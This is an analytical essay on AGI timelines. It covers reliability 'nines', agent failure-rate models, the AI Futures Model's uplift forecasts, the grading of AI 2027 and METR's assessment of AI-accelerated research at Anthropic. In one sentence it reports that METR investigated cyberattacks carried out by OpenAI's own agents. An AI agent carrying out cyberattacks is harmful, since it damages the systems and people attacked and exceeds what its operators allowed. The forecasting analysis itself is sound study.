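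Parallel work shortens the wait by only a year on average, because both ideas are needed and the wait lasts until the slower one arrives. Assuming parallel work is reasonable here because LeCun's company works on world models while other groups work on memory, and neither has to wait for the other.

Unknown gaps lengthen the expected wait. Each time models mastered one version of ARC-AGI, its makers found another ability to test. If each idea has a one-in-three chance of revealing the need for another, the expected number of ideas needed rises from two to three, and the mean wait rises to six years. But the first version of the test lasted five years, the second a little over one, and the third about six months. This shortening doesn't fit well with a constant rate of discovery, unless most of those gaps never needed a discovery.

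The missing-ideas view is weakest on this last point, because its supporters have often been right that models lacked an ability but wrong about what it would take to supply it. ARC Prize expected the gap between people and machines in efficient exploration to persist, but six months after launch it had closed. If each of the two ideas has an even chance of being unnecessary, the mean wait falls to two years, and there is a one-in-four chance that no new idea is needed. If none is needed, the remaining time depends on compute and engineering, and can again be estimated from them.

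If we measure progress in ideas, four have come since 2017 and two remain, so less is left to do than has been done. This ratio is even less reliable than the ones based on compute. A list that began with the first trainable neural networks would have many more entries, and the next two ideas may be harder than the last four.

The calculation also estimates the date of a discovery, and AGI would come after that. Two years passed between the finding that writing out steps helps models and the first models trained to reason, and six years passed between the transformer and GPT-4. Adding two years for development raises the mean from four years to six, or about the end of 2032.

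## Driverless cars and the effort that reliability takes

Two years may be far too short to turn a discovery into a dependable product. Driverless cars are the usual example for the claim that the last part of a problem can take more work than everything before it. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself along roads in 1986, and forty years later most car trips still need a human driver.

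### From a good demonstration to a taxi service

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert by itself. The best entrant drove just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won. Two years later, six teams finished DARPA's Urban Challenge, in which cars had to obey traffic rules among other vehicles on a closed military base. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009.

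Within five years the cars looked nearly finished. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, took a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and remembers it as perfect. He thought the technology was very close, and so did many others. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. General Motors planned to launch a taxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise.

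All of these dates passed. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

Waymo opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. More than two years later, Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The miles Waymo lists for its five main areas add up to 271 million by June 2026, so the total has doubled about every five months since the first million.

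Over that distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had in the same places, or about 3 instead of 58. Crashes in which an airbag went off were 82% rarer. The research has passed peer review, but the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record is still too short to tell us much about deaths alone, because American drivers have roughly one fatality per 80 million miles and would have had only three or four over the same distance.

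The spending supports the claim about the last part. Court filings put Google's costs from 2009 to 2015 at $1.1 billion, and Waymo raised over $11 billion between 2020 and 2024. Some of that money paid for cars and expansion into new cities rather than reliability, but most of the cost clearly came after the perfect ride.

### Karpathy's nines

Karpathy explained the delay to Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first "nine" of reliability. Reaching 99% takes a second nine, and reaching 99.9% takes a third. Karpathy holds that every nine takes the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

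If he is right and a product needs five nines, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is a fifth of the work. But the number of nines depends on the unit. Patel estimates that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is 5.6 nines per mile but 4.6 per ten-mile trip. The difference between two systems depends less on the unit. A 95% reduction in serious crashes puts Waymo about 1.3 nines ahead of human drivers, whether counted by the mile or by the trip.

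Karpathy expected that it would take about a decade before a company could employ an AI agent like an intern. His reasons included agents' weak computer use, poor handling of images and sound, and lack of continual learning. He considered these problems solvable but hard. He said the ten-year estimate came from intuition, after 15 years of watching predictions in the field fail.

Soon afterwards, in January 2026, he wrote that the share of his code produced by agents had risen from about 20% to about 80% within weeks. This is consistent with the argument about nines, because a programmer who reads the results can make good use of an agent that still fails often.

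### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord gave this kind of argument a form that data can test. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life, *h*:

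chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model would fit if long tasks were chains of steps and failing any one step ruined the whole task, which suggested to Ord that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

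The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows directly:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns give the time until the stricter horizon also reaches 16 hours, at METR's original doubling time and at the one reported in November 2026.

| Required success | Horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
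|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 66 months | 34 months |

Beyond 99%, each further nine divides the horizon by ten, which takes 3.3 doublings to make up. That is two years at the older pace, close to what Karpathy's team managed at Tesla, and one year at the newer pace. So with a constant failure rate and steady doublings, his rule holds for calendar time but not for compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a nine that takes a year needs a training run five times as large as the one before.

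### Why the measured 80% horizons are shorter

Ord's formula puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's measurements are consistently lower:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 19 minutes | 10 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 1.1 hours | 32 minutes | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 10% |
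| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.5 hours | 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | at most 19% |

Models therefore fail more often on short tasks than the formula predicts, and less often on tasks beyond their 50% horizon. In February 2026 a new analysis of METR's data persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted a curve with a second parameter, *k*:

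chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the original formula. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. The values of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which predicts that the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, well within the measured range. But a *k* of 0.6 makes very high reliability look much further away, because it cuts the 99% horizon of the 16-hour model from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. METR's type of curve, fitted to the two horizons of Claude Mythos Preview, gives about 4 minutes. The data aren't enough to tell which of these curves is right, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

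METR's way of fitting its curve may explain part of the shortfall. METR (2026) found in March that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Other reasonable methods raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and cut the 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both of the largest corrections applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 30%, almost exactly what Ord first predicted. But the two corrections need not apply together, so this is the most favourable case for the constant rate.

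Differences between tasks can also produce this pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then 12 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.7 hours, a ratio of 22%, even though its failure rate stays constant during each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it also undermines the 2026 reading, because a curve of success against task length can't show that failures become rarer as an agent works, however precisely the curve is measured. The same curve could occur even if the failure rate rose during every task.

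Tests that vary the length of one kind of task are more informative. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) ran 10,664 attempts and found that a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models were nearly perfect up to a certain length, and then their success rate collapsed. So Ord's first model seems a fair approximation within many kinds of task, even if it fails across a mixed set.

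In four experiments, Zhao asked two openly available reasoning models to complete either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The models did worse in the longer version even on the early steps that both versions shared, mostly because the longer prompts contained more material. A long task is therefore harder than its extra steps alone would make it, so it is risky to infer performance on a month's work from performance on a day's.

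### Checking and trying again

A car can't undo a collision, but an agent can often run a test, find its mistake and try again, which can make it much more reliable. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and fails at a constant rate, it completes each of the task's 64 quarter-hour pieces 98.9% of the time. If a check after each piece catches nine failures in ten, and the agent then fixes what the check caught, its success rate on each piece rises to 99.9%. Its chance of completing the whole task then rises from 50% to 93%, without any improvement in the model.

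Retrying can fix careless errors, but it works less well when an agent fails for the same reason each time. If the agent lacks a skill, the task needs a better model or a person. With an even chance of success on each independent attempt, an agent would succeed at least once in seven attempts 99% of the time. But GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it had an even chance on the rest, seven attempts would raise its success rate only from 50% to 66%. This pattern is common. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data agreed completely, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of easy questions, the best model also made most of its errors on a few questions that it nearly always failed.

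Patel also argued that much of the time spent on driverless cars went into perception and common sense, which language models already have to some degree. He added that a car's computer must react at once, and that each additional car costs far more than another copy of a program. Karpathy accepted the last point and said that bits were "a million times easier" than the physical world. He was less sure about perception, since models still had many gaps.

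His main reply was that software errors can be as serious as car crashes. One mistake in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people. Agents also work in large numbers. If 10,000 agents worked around the clock and each made one disastrous mistake every seven years, the same rate as Patel's drivers, there would be about four such mistakes a day. METR investigated cyberattacks by OpenAI's own agents in August 2026, so the danger is no longer hypothetical.

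Driverless taxis also have a kind of human checking. Karpathy pointed out that remote staff help Waymo's cars, so the company has partly moved the human work out of sight. Offices that use agents may do the same, with employees reviewing work they used to produce. METR (2026) warned in January that this review may not decrease in proportion to the number of failures, because better models fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

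### Which work resembles driving

Work resembles driving when an error does harm before anyone can catch it. Examples include making payments, changing a live database, giving urgent medical advice and operating machinery. METR says some jobs that are critical and hard to check are worth automating only above 98% success. In work like this, the number of nines of reliability required may well determine how much effort remains.

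Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because a proof checker can easily reject any number of failed attempts. Code with good tests is close to that extreme, and so are many machine-learning experiments, where researchers expect most ideas to fail. AI has also improved fastest in these fields.

Much office work lies between the two. Its mistakes are rarely dangerous, but nobody has an automatic test for a good strategy memo. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, found that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information for themselves. METR has since found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people often disagree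 about whether a colleague has done a long task well. Agents are also weak at using a computer by sight, where METR estimated that their time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software.

The remaining distance therefore depends on how reliable AGI must be when nobody checks its work. Going from Astra's reported 40 hours to a work year takes 5.6 doublings at 50% success. Requiring 99% success adds 6.1 doublings if the failure rate is constant, or 10.2 if *k* is 0.6. The total of 11.7 to 15.8 doublings would take three and a half to almost five years at the recent pace, and the higher total is nearly equal to the 16 doublings since GPT-2.

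*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) defines AGI as at least matching human reliability and gives 99.999% as an example. People are that reliable at some things, including driving a mile. But on METR's original tasks, people succeeded only about half the time once a task took an hour and a half, though some gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. METR also cites research in which people got even trivial tasks wrong once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Companies get dependable work from such people through tests, reviews and second opinions, and an AI working within the same checks would not need to be as reliable on its own.

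## The AI Futures Model: from remaining distance to a date

Dividing the remaining distance by today's speed gives the wrong date if AI takes over more and more of the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built a model to calculate how the speed would change. The group published the current version, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 and has updated its forecasts every few months since. As of August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was November 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland, who uses the same model with different inputs, had a median of January 2030.

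### How research feeds back into itself

The model measures capability in effective compute. Training compute grows with spending and chip supply, and software efficiency grows through research. The pace of research depends on coding labour from people and AI, the compute available for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) connects these parts in a loop. When effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The company then sets up experiments faster and finds better training methods sooner, which raises effective compute again.

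Several things slow the loop down. Coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so a hundred times as much coding labour speeds up coding only about tenfold. Experiments also need chips, however quickly someone writes the code. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. Discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out. The model represents how quickly this happens with a number, β, where making software ten times as efficient takes 10^β times as much accumulated research.

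Better taste can offset this. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency improves AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^m. If *m* is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating without new chips. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, *m* was less than β, and each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last when only taste was improving. But he was very unsure of those inputs, and when simulations drew them from his whole range, the doublings got faster in 38% of runs.

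### Three milestones

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of a present-day company's compute, it gets as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | It is also an Automated Coder, and with 1% of the compute its taste equals that of a staff who are all as good as the best researcher |
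| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

Top-Expert-Dominating AI belongs to the most demanding family of AGI definitions. The Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone. People could still be useful after it arrives, because its definition compares AI working alone with people who have no AI. The group focuses on it because automated coding would speed up the research that leads to the other two milestones.

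The date of the first milestone depends mainly on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Nobody can measure that before one exists, so the group infers it from a trend.

### Time horizons, uplift and revenue

At first the group used METR's time horizons. It extended the trend of horizon length against effective compute until the horizon was long enough for an Automated Coder. But nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo required three years at 80% success, and by April he required one year.

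The shape of the trend matters even more. When Kokotajlo replaced his faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one in December, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Lifland gives about 90% probability to horizons growing faster than exponentially. He argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. Others find these arguments unconvincing.

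In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. They put the most trust in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. They estimate today's uplift and how fast it is growing, then use the model to calculate the effective compute at which AI could do all the coding.

Uplift has a clearer finishing point than the time horizon, but it is hard to measure. METR's trials found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. The true figure was probably higher, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a trial that might make them work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much they get done.

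The third method uses company revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends that relationship and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers, and no particular amount marks the milestone. The estimated date also depends on the assumed growth rate. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, but the group expects this to slow and uses five- to sevenfold. If the milestone came at ten times today's revenue (an arbitrary figure), it would be 12 months away at the historical rate and 14 to 17 months away at the group's rates.

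All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because the same person chose the inputs each time and every method relies on the same forecast of effective compute. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had already seen the results of a simple uplift model. They also acknowledge that they may have steered towards their existing views without noticing.

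### The uplift calculation

The simple uplift model has three inputs:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift at full automation − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the speed that AI adds. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

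The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings left | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 14 months | 4.2 | 59 | July 2031 |
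| Automated Coder needs 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The finishing point matters least, because the date depends on its logarithm. Raising it from 10 to 100 delays the date by only 17 months. The full model's median finishing point is 32, which Kokotajlo lowered because AI could replace people while using more effort than they do. The doubling time matters most, since it multiplies everything else. Changing all the inputs together can move the date by years. An uplift of 1.2 now, a finishing point of 32 and a doubling time of 14 months would put the Automated Coder in early 2035. An uplift of 4, a finishing point of 10 and a doubling time of 3.5 months would put it in early 2027.

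The evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's employees, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. Uplift minus one grew 12-fold in seven months, so it doubled about every two months. The second figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

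Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor in both surveys, the factor cancels out and the doubling time doesn't change. The change in method between the surveys is a bigger concern. The first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from whom Anthropic asked and how it averaged the answers.

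There is also a theoretical reason to expect steady doublings. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the tasks almost instantly and people have to do the rest. The work then goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast, so

uplift − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds that AI can do a task picked at random. An uplift of 2 means AI does half the tasks, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. If *f* follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, each doubling of effective compute multiplies these odds by the same factor.

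In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa applies this rule to AI research as a whole. He assumes that in early 2026 algorithms improved fivefold a year and compute grew 2.6-fold a year. At those rates, his range for how readily capability turns into automation implies that uplift minus one doubles every 5 to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's five months at the fast end. With a doubling time of about nine months, near the middle of the range, Kokotajlo's other two inputs would give late 2029.

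The remaining distance looks modest on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's surveys imply 3.6 doublings in seven months, and 4.2 remain on Kokotajlo's estimate. On a linear scale, however, the field has covered only one nineteenth of the way from an uplift of 1 to an uplift of 20.

### How the forecast has moved

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (a slightly stronger milestone) | 2028 | 2030 |
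| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group became well known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing, and suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

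In December 2025, the new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder (the slightly stronger milestone) in January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially, or September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model predicted December 2031.

About two of the five years came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner. As an extreme example, Lifland said on AXRP that an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve almost nothing if software were already close to its theoretical limit. The old model had also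 overestimated how much partly capable AI would help, in part because of a bug.

The other three years came about equally from new estimates of the inputs, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and treating experiment compute as a limit on research. Corrections to the model therefore moved the date more than new evidence about AI did. The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's output because Lifland had distrusted the old model and had already put his median at 2030.

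The revision in April 2026 came mostly from new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier after METR published its larger set of tasks and new results for models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes a constant four months.

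The August update, which added uplift and revenue, moved the medians slightly earlier. Since then, the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no delay from regulation or a deliberate pause. The ranges remained very wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would come after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029.

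These forecasts are already out of date. In November, after METR estimated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures how fast each quantity predicted in the scenario had moved, as a percentage of the predicted pace. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026 and rose to about 75% in July with more data. In August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

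Individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue hit about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

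The story was also only partly right about events. Its account of coding agents in 2025 and early 2026 was largely right, but its mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, since China does not seem to have merged its AI companies' projects as described. According to the AI Futures Project, the largest miss was public attention to AI, which had not increased at all in the survey it used. That has little bearing on how fast the technology advances.

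Kokotajlo uses the pace as a fourth way to estimate a date. The scenario reached full coding automation 21 months after publication, so

months from April 2025 = 21 ÷ pace

A pace of 75% gives 28 months, or August 2027. The range from 70% to 90% gives dates from October 2027 back to March 2027, and 60% gives March 2028. The method is useful because it covers many kinds of evidence at once, and Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of it.

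But the ratio may not stay constant. In the scenario's first year, most progress came from larger training runs and ordinary research, while later progress depends on AI speeding up research. Uplift is the best guide to that later part, and it was well behind. At the end of 2025, the authors estimated that uplift was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the scenario. In February they also noted that growth in compute and staff would probably slow. At a 65% pace, the period from coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and allowing for this slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

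### Inputs that rest on judgement

The full model has 33 inputs, only some of which are supported by data. Kwa found that changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland set this input by estimating how hard various increases in the time horizon would be, before seeing what date his estimates implied, and gave some weight to past data. When AXRP's host suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend to extend.

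Kwa's own model is a useful check because it has only eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. It is deliberately cautious in assuming that AI never automates all of AI research and that the remaining human tasks always limit the pace. Its median date for 99% automation is still 2032. In his formula, 99% automation is an uplift of 100, which is 2.3 doublings beyond the 20 that Kokotajlo requires. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The broad forecast therefore doesn't depend on the complicated parts of the AI Futures Model, though its exact dates do. Kwa built his model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, so it is a better test of the structure than of the inputs.

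A reader of the August update pointed out that a large uplift doesn't show that AI can work alone, because multiplying human work by any amount still gives zero if there are no humans. The full model addresses this by letting the automated share of coding tasks reach 100% at a finite level of capability. Its curve would level off at 105% if it could continue past that point, a number Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. Reaching 100% is a reasonable assumption if AI eventually learns to do every coding task, but the uplift data can't show when it will.

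Halstead sees a related risk that AI's judgement and trustworthiness will improve more slowly than its technical skill. They would then become the main obstacle, and uplift would grow more slowly. He also thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The model also doesn't represent training data separately. It assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, an assumption that may fail where developers can't generate artificial examples or check the answers. Lifland thinks modelling data would delay the date somewhat. In December he adjusted the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032 for his own estimate, mainly because of data and possible undiscovered mistakes. He made a smaller correction for unknown mistakes than he had for the old model, because the group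 had tested the new one more thoroughly.

The model's estimate of the distance to general AI is weakest at the step from automated research to expert ability at everything else. The group itself calls the translation between the two very rough. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats this step as just another milestone of AI research. People who expect AGI much later often think that collecting data in other fields will delay it, and faster AI research would not necessarily remove that obstacle. A company could automate its own research long before it had enough examples of good legal strategy or management.

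Kokotajlo answers that automated research would find ways around such limits. He considers continual learning and learning from few examples the most plausible gaps in current AI. He thinks AI could plausibly match people at both within a few years, though he says he doesn't know. He also suspects that much larger versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research without either ability, by learning from many deployed copies and retraining often. That automated research would then quickly find the missing methods. His argument is plausible for gaps that a better algorithm can fill, but less convincing where progress depends on trials with patients or decisions whose results take years to appear, because adding researchers can't speed up those results.

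## METR's 2026 assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

If AI does a growing share of AI research, a lot of remaining work can take little time. Cotra's central 2020 estimate of the compute required leaves 4.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute to gain, which would take about five years at ninefold annual growth. If progress were twice as fast, it would take two and a half years. If progress started at twice the speed and the pace kept doubling every year, it would take 17 months.

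| Remaining work, in years at the old pace | Months at 1.3 times that pace | Months at 2 times | Months at 3 times | Months at 2 times now, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 46 | 30 | 20 | 17 |
| 10 | 92 | 60 | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | 185 | 120 | 80 | 36 |

In the last column, quadrupling the remaining work from 5 years to 20 only about doubles the time it takes. Misjudging the amount of work left therefore matters less than misjudging how fast research is going and whether it is still speeding up. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure that speed from inside Anthropic.

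### What METR examined and found

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

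METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

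### How firm the doubling is

METR's estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the recent gains. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could be the better guide.

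The acceleration on the public index is closer to a factor of 1.4. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the record rose by about 19 points a year, compared with a trend of 14. If the period ends at GPT-6 Astra instead, the rate is about 15 points a year and the acceleration nearly disappears.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) A single jump would be little help in predicting next year's progress, whereas a steeper slope would be expected to continue. Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against a single jump alone, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, less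 than a doubling, also fits well.

Lewis's objection to capability scales also applies here because nobody can show that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure.

METR relied mainly on evidence other than the index. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Because of the redactions, outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case and have to trust METR on the rest. METR adds that much of the most informative evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its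 researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The two estimates rest on much of the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence for either. However, METR found that Anthropic's public account had understated the company's progress, even though a company preparing to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate it.

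### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

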